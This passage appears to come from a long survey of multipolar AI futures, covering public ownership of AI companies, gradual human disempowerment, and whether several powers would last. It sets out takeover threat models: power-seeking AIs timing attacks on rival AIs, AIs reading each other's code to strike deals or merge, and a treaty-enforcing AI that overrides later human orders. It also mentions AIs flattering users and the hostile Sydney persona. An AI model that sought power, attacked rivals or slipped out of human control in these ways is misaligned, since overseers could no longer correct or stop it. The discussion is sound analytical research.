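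OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly suggested a much smaller stake, with each of the leading AI companies giving 5% of its equity to American public funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI was worth about $850 billion at the time, so its contribution would have come to roughly $125 for each American. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted in June that President Trump also wanted the public to have a stake, but that no legal mechanism for it existed.

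An older idea is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company promises to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large, for example half of everything above $1 trillion a year. Companies are more willing to make this promise because such profits are unlikely for any one of them, so it costs almost nothing today. But the promise may be hard to enforce, since a company that rich would have the best lawyers and perhaps more power than the court.

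| Scheme | What the public receives | Effect on who commands | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall commitment | Part of extraordinary profits | None | The company may break its promise |
| Tax on profits or capital | Revenue to spend or pay out as dividends | Little | Owners can move their investments |
| Public shares with votes | Dividends and any rise in value | The government gains a say in each company | The government regulates what it owns |
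| Wide private shareholding | Whatever people can afford to buy | Influence spreads among shareholders | People without savings get nothing |

Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, observed that Sanders's plan has two aims, democratic control and a share of the returns. Schneier welcomed both but reached a very different conclusion about how to achieve them. The aims can conflict. A fund with half the votes in every large AI company would give anyone who captured the government great power over those companies, and would make it easier for a president to get loyal AI systems. A fund that held shares without votes would avoid this danger but give the public no control.

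Even a small government stake in an AI company can distort the government's decisions. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the conflict between the government's interest as an owner and its duty as a regulator, since a strict safety rule could lower the value of its own shares. R Street Institute (2026), in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and prefers broad taxes and general rules. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for full public ownership.

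Bostrom would instead let people all over the world, including in rival countries, buy shares in the leading AGI companies. He calculates that if the American state owned AGI and every American had an equal stake, the worldwide Gini coefficient would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of humanity would have no stake. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for ordinary share ownership. On these figures, private ownership would be slightly more equal worldwide, though an American with no savings would have no stake instead of an equal one.

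Bostrom wants governments to reassure investors by pledging not to nationalize the companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them. Depending on how governments interpreted the pledge, it could rule out the heavy taxes that Trammell and Patel think necessary. Without those taxes, even shares that were widely held at first would gradually become concentrated among the people who save most. Bostrom intends his model only for the period before full superintelligence, so governments could in principle rely on shareholding first and taxes later. But investors who had bought shares because of the pledge would object, and by then they might be very powerful.

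Bostrom also considers a future so rich that unequal shares hardly matter. If one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, every human alive today could have about ten solar systems. But this would be a gift, and nobody could demand it if the owner changed their mind.

### How rivalry limits what a power can share

The number of powers still affects distribution, because owners can move their capital between countries. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves existing equipment in place but makes all new investments in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. If capital earns 100%, that happens within a year.

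Today, large countries can pressure tax havens. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on their American payments if they did not report American account holders, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Tax havens have small economies because they have few people. But if robots did all the work, a country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined, and nobody could then safely impose sanctions on it. Owners might also move their machines into international waters or space.

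The arithmetic of the two savers also applies to states. If capital returns 10% a year, a state that pays half of that return to its citizens grows by 5% a year, while a rival that pays out a tenth grows by 9%. If the two start out equal, the rival will be ten times as large in under 60 years. The first state might have to cut its dividend to pay for its defence. In an interview with Forethought, Trammell discussed whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after AGI.

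Rivalry can also help ordinary people because competing companies have to sell AI services cheaply, so customers receive gains that a monopolist would have kept. This benefit depends on the number of companies, though, and a single world government could preserve it by blocking mergers. Several powers could also agree on a common tax, and AI might help them detect cheating.

A single power could tax capital as heavily as its rulers liked, because owners would have no other country to move their money to. It might use the revenue to pay everyone a generous income, which rival powers could perhaps not afford. It might also spend the revenue on monuments to its rulers, and owners still couldn't avoid the tax by moving their money abroad.

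## How humans could lose influence among many powers with aligned AI

To ask who commands a power and who shares its gains is to assume that some humans stay in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans in general could lose their influence even if no AI rebels and no dictator takes over. Companies, governments and individuals would replace people with AI one role at a time, each time for a sensible local reason, until people could no longer steer the economy, the state or their own culture. The number of powers could stay the same throughout.

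### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
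4. Where the systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, humans could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all want to earn a living. The customer can pay for it because somebody needs the customer's work. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People therefore do most of the work and, through their spending, decide what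 much of it is for.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, but AGI could also do the work they left to people. Workers would lose their wages and much of their power as consumers, and strikes would achieve nothing. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand over decisions as well as tasks, because a company that waits for a human to approve each investment will lose business to one that doesn't. People may also stop training for careers that they expect AI to take over, which would speed up the change.

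People could lose influence in relative or absolute terms. If a household's income grows tenfold while the economy grows a thousandfold, the household is much richer, but its share of the economy falls by 99%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land and energy because AI-run businesses can pay more for them, though entertainment might still be nearly free.

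### Taxpayers, soldiers and storytellers

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. In South Korea and Taiwan, for example, autocratic governments invested in public education, which helped both countries become democracies within two generations. A government with automated police and tax revenue from AI companies would have less reason to invest in education and less to fear from protests.

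Here too the loss could be relative. Crime might fall and public services improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means, until it was hard to tell what difference a vote had made. If the loss were absolute, the state would treat human decisions as a security risk and remove people from the process altogether.

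In a less familiar argument, about culture, Kulveit and colleagues say that beliefs and customs spread from person to person, somewhat like organisms that live on a host. Harmful beliefs have always been common, but a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems create ideas and pass them to one another, an idea that ruins human communities could still spread.

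They give the small early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text became available as training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was slight, but the persona spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

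### How losses spread when every AI obeys

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI and paid everyone an income to replace lost wages, people would become dependent on the state just as it was ceasing to depend on them. Other remedies have similar problems. Regulators who protect people from manipulative media gain power over what people may hear. More direct democracy gives more weight to public opinion, which AI-made media may already have shaped. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

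Humans could lose influence even if every AI does exactly what its owner intends. In a city with such AIs, the power company's AI might sell electricity to data centres because they bid the most. The bank's AI might lend to automated factories because they repay more reliably than households, and the mayor's AI might recommend giving the factories land because they pay most of the city's taxes. A retired teacher might then no longer be able to afford to heat a small flat.

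The mayor could ignore the advice, but the factories might then move to another city. Making the mayor's AI more obedient would not solve this problem. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers such a loss of control the baseline outcome even if developers align AI with its users and makers.

### Failures that no single agent causes

Andrew Critch had described a similar danger four years earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). He coined the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. One example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives if different people lead at different times, or if someone wanders off and has to catch up.

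In Critch's main story, the "production web", companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, energy and robot-made goods, and eventually need nothing from outside the group. Because people receive many cheap products, regulators cannot show that anyone is harmed. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the web too much to shut it down, and it gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

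Critch then describes versions in which the software replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. They end the same way because the pressure to produce more quickly and cheaply is the same. We can therefore attribute the disaster to the many agents that each contributed to it, which suggests giving every agent a strong preference for keeping humans alive and in control, or to competition, which suggests reducing the pressure. Critch wants to do both. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, adds that market structure, such as whether there are monopolies or unions, explains more in these cases than the choices of particular firms.

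One reader objected that the stories assume too much efficiency, since large firms can survive for a long time without adopting the best methods, and customers may rebel against automation. The production web is also an imperfect example of failure with aligned AI. Critch says that the companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which training has shaped to produce good business results. If nobody intended those objectives, misalignment is partly to blame.

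### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organizations have two incentives to look after ordinary people: people bring in money, as taxpayers or workers, and they can threaten these organizations' hold on power, by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labour removes the first incentive and may weaken the second.

The evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved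 more than $300,000 per citizen.

These cases show that a government that doesn't need its people's work may or may not neglect them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overlooks this variation when it states that most citizens of rentier states such as Oman live in abject poverty. But it reasonably concludes that governments should pass taxes on AI use before they lose the incentive to.

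Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that autocrats in Oman and elsewhere built welfare states because they feared revolt. They do not expect such fear to protect people after AGI, since AI surveillance and cheap drones could defeat an uprising. They put more hope in strong democratic institutions and in technology that keeps people useful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly looks for an arrangement that would give citizens the kind of leverage workers have when they can withhold their labour.

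Oil is an imperfect comparison. Oil states need engineers and foreign customers, and they know the oil may run out, which gives them a reason to develop other industries. AI could remove all these limits. On the other hand, most oil states were poor and had weak institutions when they struck oil, while many countries that will receive large revenues from AI are already rich democracies.

### Models and measurements

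Researchers have begun to model parts of this argument, but much of it is still stated only in words. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment, even in military systems alone, needs a formal framework that clearly defines it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts effective human agency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). A low score describes only one moment, and disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. A country under military occupation might score close to 0 and still recover, as many have. The scale does not show how influence is divided among people, so a society where a small elite holds the influence could in principle score the same as one where the broad public does.

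*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a system that can act only by talking to its user. The system gains control as the user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how soon that happens. A developer might therefore test the system before launch, correctly find that no single answer can do much harm, and still release a system that ends up making the user's decisions.

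Some evidence also comes from real use of chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies conversations in which a chatbot may leave people with a distorted view of reality, lead them to value judgments that are not really their own, or prompt them to act against their values. The paper argues that if teams of humans and AI assistants outcompete people who work alone, and the assistants distort the teams' judgment, more and more important work will depart from what people value. The conversations are evidence of distortion in individual cases, but its spread through the economy is still a prediction.

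Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring disempowerment through AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. But a rise in any of these could be harmless. A company that let AI make all its decisions might serve its customers better. The measures would show how much people had handed over to AI, but not whether they could take it back.

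### Would AI advisers warn us?

In the most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the human owners of capital, and governments could tax any wages that AIs earned. He therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies could lose control when truthful superintelligent advisers would tell them what was coming. Only a few leaders would need to coordinate, and all of them would have a strong interest in doing so.

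Kulveit answered that formal power does not always remain real power. The British tax authority still collects money in the name of His Majesty, but the King has little say in how much it collects or what happens to the money. People at the top of a large organization often serve the organization more than it serves them. If a government's AI systems are aligned with the government as an institution, its leaders might end up approving decisions they no longer make. If the systems are instead loyal to the president personally, the country has become something close to a dictatorship.

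Another reader pointed out that Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British monarchs gave up power partly because they knew this history. On that reading, the example resembles a violent AI takeover more than a gradual one. But the same reader thought persuasion also played a part. Aristocrats read Voltaire and other commoners because these were the best writers available, and some came to agree with them. AI writers might similarly persuade people to give power to AI, though people who disliked that message could afford AI writers of their own.

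Good advice also helps only leaders who want it. One commenter asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today. A co-author of the disempowerment paper suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that gives them wealth and power for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases. Once some had accepted, others would have to follow or fall behind. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to divide the benefits.

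These answers make it plausible that leaders could lose control, but they don't show it is likely. A leader who can order an AI to explain its decisions honestly has a tool that George III lacked. The advice-channel model still gives some reason for concern, because leaders who have received good advice for years might stop asking for explanations.

### Could people respond later?

Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it better once it begins. Coups and AI takeovers might succeed before anyone could react, so he would work on preventing those first. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, similarly expects humans to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

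But the warning signs could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified economic model, inspired by the work of economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for some time and then collapse before automation is complete. Voters who judged by their pay would not see a problem until late. The remedies depend on elections, courts and public debate, so they may also grow weaker as the need for them becomes clearer. The right to vote could lose its value even if humans keep it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which robots become legal persons and humans end up as a minority of the electorate.

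*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a financial crash or a popular revolt against automation could stop the process halfway. People might use the pause to change course, or they might come out of it with a government that automates faster.

It is also unclear how strong the pressure to replace people would be. Suppose human owners spend 5% of their income from capital on living well, while fully automated rivals spend only 1%, and both reinvest the rest at the same return. By the time the rivals' capital has grown 10,000-fold, the humans' capital will have grown about 6,900-fold. If human oversight also cuts their return by a fifth, their capital will have grown only about 1,200-fold. In this example, supporting people costs little, and most of the disadvantage comes from human oversight. Davidson would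 avoid the loss from oversight by letting an aligned AI invest unsupervised, which makes sense only if the owner can be confident that the AI is aligned.

### Is handing over control bad?

Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. We don't let ten-year-olds make major decisions, and compared with a superintelligence we might all be like ten-year-olds. He would judge the decisions by whether they are good for people.

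Some research supports this on a small scale. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews models and experiments in which people delegate choices to artificial agents. In one set of models, delegation spread influence more equally and satisfied minorities more often. In a simulated group facing a shared risk, choosing a ready-made agent was the most beneficial option in the long run. But those groups chose to delegate under rules that somebody else enforced, and a civilization that delegated everything would have nobody outside it to do that.

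People can delegate and still keep their influence. A patient who lets a surgeon operate gives up control for a few hours but can refuse the next operation or choose another surgeon. Giving aligned AI a lot of work may be wise as long as people can take it back. If they can't, they are relying on the AI to stay aligned forever, and on its designers to have asked for the right things.

### How large is the risk?

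Estimates of this risk differ widely. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In 2024 Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave an additional 50% chance that humanity would go extinct by gradually ceding control of the Earth to AGI.

Part of the gap comes from what people mean by alignment. Kulveit means roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without gross errors. Davidson accepted this definition and still thought that if AI met it, gradual disempowerment would be much less worrying than power-seeking AI. He takes more seriously a world where AIs don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned, for example because they flatter their users and play down distant risks. He notes that even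 there, millions of AI researchers might improve alignment before the damage was done.

A co-author replied that the risk is worth considering if it is plausible enough, even if it doesn't match the risk from coups or misalignment. The co-author also expected the safest AI to be noticeably less capable. Companies might then know how to build aligned AI and still use less aligned AI because their competitors did. In that case the danger would come from competition and misalignment together, which is more plausible than disempowerment with perfectly aligned AI but less distinctive.

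### One power or many, with people needed or not

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk. A set of scenarios based on the number of powers might therefore include it only in multipolar worlds. That would be right if rivalry between powers caused the loss, because a single power could then prevent it. But if institutions neglect people because they no longer need them, a single power could neglect them too.

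| | People needed | People not needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Several powers** | Rivalry rewards states whose people are healthy and skilled | Rivalry penalizes states that spend on people or wait for their approval |
| **One power** | The ruler needs people's work, but they cannot leave for another state | No rival penalizes generosity, and nothing rewards it |

The world of the past two centuries belongs in the top left cell. A state with sick and illiterate workers had a weaker economy and a weaker army, so competition between states often helped ordinary people. Drago and Laine cite a much older case. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could afford bronze weapons ruled. Once large numbers of ordinary men had iron weapons, power and wealth became less unequal. But people can be needed without being free, as when plantation owners needed enslaved workers and held them by force. People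 gain most when the work requires education and willing cooperation.

Under a single power that still needed people, workers could strike but not emigrate. The rulers might also need votes. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that must win majority approval and can use AI to change people's opinions cheaply. A lone elite has a reason to divide the public, but competition between two elites can reverse that incentive. The model covers elites within one society, but its result suggests that a single world power would benefit from having rival parties.

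If several powers no longer need people, competition between those powers is likely to hurt people, because money that a state spends on schools or pensions can't be spent on chips and robots. Critch thinks runaway production is more likely in such a world than under a single power. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries limit AI to protect their citizens, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least power. Having several powers might still offer some protection. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity's resilience has rested on having many parts that fail in different ways. But powers under the same pressure could all fail in the same way. Even if one country did protect its people, it might not admit millions of foreigners whose work it didn't need.

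A single power that does not need people could give everyone a comfortable life and a real vote, or it could ignore them. Neglect does not require rivalry. No competitor forced Equatorial Guinea's president to leave children without clinics, but oil money allowed him to. A well-meaning world government could also lose control gradually, if its officials came to approve whatever their AI systems recommended or if its culture drifted. Its companies might still compete, so most of Critch's story could happen under one government. In one version, though, some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies and the others follow, which requires several governments. A world government could keep the rules strict if it noticed the problem in time.

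Competition between powers can therefore help people while the powers need them and harm them afterwards. This weakens the case for using the number of powers as a main axis, because the effect of having several may reverse over time. The number probably matters most during the transition, when each power automates partly because the others do. A single power could choose to automate more slowly and keep people in useful work for longer.

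Whether people are needed is not a good main axis either. This is fairly easy to observe, for example in labour's share of income, but once AGI and robots could do all human work, nearly every future would fall in the right-hand column. Whether people keep their influence would divide those futures better, though it is harder to measure. One practical test is whether people can still reverse a decision they dislike. For example, if a city votes to close a data centre, an observer can check whether it closes.

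## Whether a world of several powers lasts

A main axis has to sort whole futures, so a future's position on it should last. If every world with several powers eventually becomes a world with one, "multipolar" describes only a period, and a scheme that groups the two separately may be splitting one future into its earlier and later stages. Deutsch and Singer expected even a well-run balance of power among states to destroy itself eventually. AI creates new ways for several powers to become one and some new ways for them to stay separate.

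### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who tentatively prefer many AIs to one, built a model of whether the first power-seeking AI would eliminate the rest. Each AI goes through a takeoff, which ends when the AI is free to pursue its goals and can plan an attack or a defence. An attack permanently disables a rival unless the rival has finished its defence.

The model uses four lengths of time. T is how long a takeoff lasts, and L is the lag between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's. A is the time an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack, and D is the time it needs for a defence. If we start the clock when the first takeoff begins, the first AI can strike at T + A, and the second is safe from L + T + D onwards. The first AI therefore wins if

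T + A < L + T + D, or more simply A < L + D.

One power results when the attack takes less time than the lag and the defence combined. The takeoff time is on both sides of this comparison, so it cancels.

This conflicts with Bostrom's view that a faster takeoff favours a single winner. He argued that a fast takeoff leaves the leader far stronger than its rival, but strength makes no difference in the model because a finished defence stops any attacker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter again if stronger attackers were more likely to win. The takeoff time also cancels out only if it is the same for both AIs. If the second AI copies the first one's methods and its takeoff is two months shorter, this has the same effect as shortening the lag by two months.

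Nobody knows these times in advance, but we can give each an average and a standard deviation and calculate the probability that L + D − A is above zero. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do this for two cases, assuming each time follows a bell curve. We can read their numbers as days.

| | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | L + D − A | Chance of one power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long lag, quick attack** | 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | 57 ± 3.3 | Almost 1 |
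| **Short lag, slow attack** | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | −12 ± 4.4 | 0.003 |

In the second case, the average is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. The standard deviation is the square root of 3² + 3² + 1², or about 4.4. Zero is 2.75 standard deviations above the average, and a normally distributed value is that high about 0.3% of the time. These cases are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that reasonable-looking inputs can make one power almost certain or almost impossible.

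Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacks may well be quicker than defences, at least at first, because in computer security an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has only a 1% chance of having fixed the flaw that the attacker uses. If the defender fixes 90 flaws and the attacker finds ten, the defence holds only about a third of the time. But a defender with the resources to find all 100 is safe, so the advantage may pass to defence as both sides spend more.

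Governments could also change these times. If A is 100 days, D is 50 and L is 51, the defender is ready after 101 days and the attacker wins by one day. If a shortage of computing power makes A and D 50% longer while L stays the same, the attacker needs 150 days and the defender is ready after 126.

### When an AI would choose to attack

The simplest version of the model has only two AIs, one that always attacks and one that always defends. Each knows which of them is ahead. They cannot bargain or see each other's choices, and they meet only once.

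If the AIs can choose, the leader has to weigh the gain from winning against the loss from failing. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It should then attack if its chance of success is above 20%. If a failed attack would bring ruinous retaliation and is worth 0, the chance has to be above 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failed attacks worse for the attacker. They also suggest keeping AIs unsure of who is ahead, since an AI that may be behind has more reason to defend itself.

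A takeover is harder when there are more rivals, because the attacker has to divide its resources and beat every rival. An AI with a 90% chance of beating each of five rivals has a 59% chance of beating all five, if the results are independent.

The assumption that AIs cannot bargain is more doubtful. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it with the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. States may fail to reach a deal because they hide their strength or cannot credibly promise not to attack later. But AIs that could read each other's code might overcome both problems. They could then coexist under a binding deal, or merge, which would produce one power without a fight.

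The model's most important assumption about whether several powers last is that the AIs meet only once, so "several powers" means that nobody won the first round. Over repeated rounds, even a small risk of takeover makes a single power nearly certain eventually, unless the risk keeps shrinking. If there were a 1% chance each year that one power overcame the rest, several powers would have an even chance of lasting 69 years, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. If the yearly chance started at 1% but halved every decade as defences improved, they would have about an 82% chance of lasting forever.

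### Outgrowing everyone else

A power might be able to dominate the others without attacking them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could get a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone.

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. AGI could make growth speed up as an economy gets larger, because output could pay for more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. In Davidson's simple version, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so an economy of size Y₀ reaches size

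Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

at time t, where k sets the overall speed. If the leader starts with 60% of world output and its rival with 40%, the leader grows one and a half times as fast from the start. By the time the leader's economy is ten times its original size, it makes 86% of the world's output, and when it is a hundred times its original size, it makes 98%. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

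Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow more as a single economy would. The United States makes about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries that make the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the others behind. Davidson thinks an AI boom could give a country that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

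Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously as an objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as China and Japan did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. An American AI might show workers in German factories how to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots there. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that made its companies rich. Davidson thinks only a very well-coordinated country could do that, such as one under a small group that had staged a coup. He thinks it is more likely that a bloc of allies would try to outgrow its authoritarian rivals by extending today's export controls on AI chips.

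A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected secrets to be much easier to keep. If AIs replaced the human staff of AI companies, no humans would know the sensitive details, so foreign spies would have nobody to recruit. The commenter thought even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This reply addresses theft, but not foreign customers taking apart the robots they buy.

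A bloc that succeeded might not stay together. If 51 of a hundred equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to form the first bloc. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology or unbreakable promises could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to prevent such a split.

Economic leads also tend to fade once the leader runs out of things to invent, but expansion into space could make a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while ahead would keep its advantage after others caught up in technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim 90% of the solar system or only 60%, especially if its rivals understood the stakes.

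A single company would find all this harder. Davidson imagines one that monopolizes the best AI and buys $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If its machines doubled in number every month, it would overtake everyone else in nine months. He had estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI, though he later found faster growth more plausible. Governments would have strong reasons to intervene well before the ninth month.

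### From treaty to world government

Several powers could also become one by agreement. Two rivals might jointly design an AI to enforce a treaty and let it overrule later orders from either side. At first it might only count weapons. If they later let it settle trade disputes and decide who may build new AI systems, it would gradually become a government, though neither side set out to create one.

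Bostrom calls the claim that a singleton will eventually form the "singleton hypothesis". In its support, he cites the long growth of human societies, as well as technologies that could help a central authority, such as better surveillance and reliable lie detection. Strong encryption might hinder such an authority. Support for a singleton could build slowly as global problems got worse, or suddenly after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. But both bodies fell far short of a singleton. The hypothesis also has no deadline, so a thousand years of several powers would not refute it.

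The political scientist Alexander Wendt goes further in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003). He starts from anarchy among states, as Waltz did, and argues that anarchy will bring about its own end. Fear drives states to improve their weapons, which makes war more destructive and gives them more reason to organize their security together. Wendt admits that this isn't enough to produce a world state, because nuclear deterrence may let states live with a standoff, and states that would all gain from a common government may not trust one another enough to create it.

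Wendt therefore adds a second force, the struggle for recognition, which he takes from the philosopher Hegel. People and groups want others to treat them as equals with rights, and those who are denied this will resist. He describes five stages and argues that only the last is stable.

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing, so any state may conquer another | Conquered peoples revolt, or equal rivals wear each other out |
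| Society of states | Each other's right to exist, though limited wars continue | Wars become costlier, and people object to dying in them |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any state can leave and rearm |
| World state | A common authority that alone may use or authorize force | Wendt thinks it lasts |

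States can skip stages or slide back, and Wendt guesses that the process will take another 100 to 200 years. The world state could leave armies under national command and have no single leader, provided it could make and enforce binding decisions. He thinks the European Union is already close to meeting these requirements within its region.

Great powers are the main obstacle to a common law, since they have the most to lose. Wendt answers that weaker states and groups will obtain more destructive weapons and band together until the great powers find it safer to accept one. AI might undermine this answer. If it gave the leading powers defences that no weaker state could get through, they could go on ignoring weaker states' demands.

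AI may also weaken Wendt's argument that a world empire would break up. He assumes that subjects can punish rulers who refuse them equality. A ruler with automated police and no need for human workers might hold on to an empire that would have collapsed in any earlier century. If so, Wendt could be right that the world will have one power but wrong that that power will have to recognize its people as equals.

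Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, rejects Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. He argues that Wendt both neglects human choice and depends on it, and that talk of inevitability distracts from the conditions that could make a world state possible. This seems right. Wendt gives good reasons to think each stage has weaknesses, but a weak arrangement can return to an earlier stage as well as advance to the next, and some last for centuries.

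### What could keep several powers going

A single winner needs a lead that is long compared with the time AI takes to improve. Suppose each new generation of AI takes four months to train and is twice as capable as the last. A company that is six months ahead can complete only one generation, or two if it is lucky, before its rival starts to catch up. An AI two to four times as capable may not be enough to disable a well-defended competitor. Each doubling may also take more work than the one before, and new chip factories and power stations take years to build. But an AI that could improve itself without a new training run might go through many generations in the same six months.

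No AI company currently has a long lead. In late 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the most capable public models. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so outsiders cannot be sure how large the gaps are. By most definitions none of these companies is yet a power, because the American and Chinese governments can still overrule the companies on their territory.

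The American government wants to keep its lead. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) quotes President Trump's promise that the United States will win the AI race. In November 2026 the United States extended its chip controls to foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. In the lag-attack-defence model, such controls lengthen the lag. The American and Chinese governments have also agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for dealing with incidents. That makes war by mistake less likely, but the two countries are still far from having a common authority.

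Weaker powers can also join forces against a leader. A power that could defeat any one of its rivals might lose to three of them together, and each rival has a reason to help the others because it could be the next target. Such coalitions are familiar from European history, but they do not always form. As Legro noted, other states did little to openly balance against the United States after 1991. Weaker powers would also have to notice the danger in time, and a leader whose AI improved every few weeks might become too strong to defeat before they had finished negotiating a coalition.

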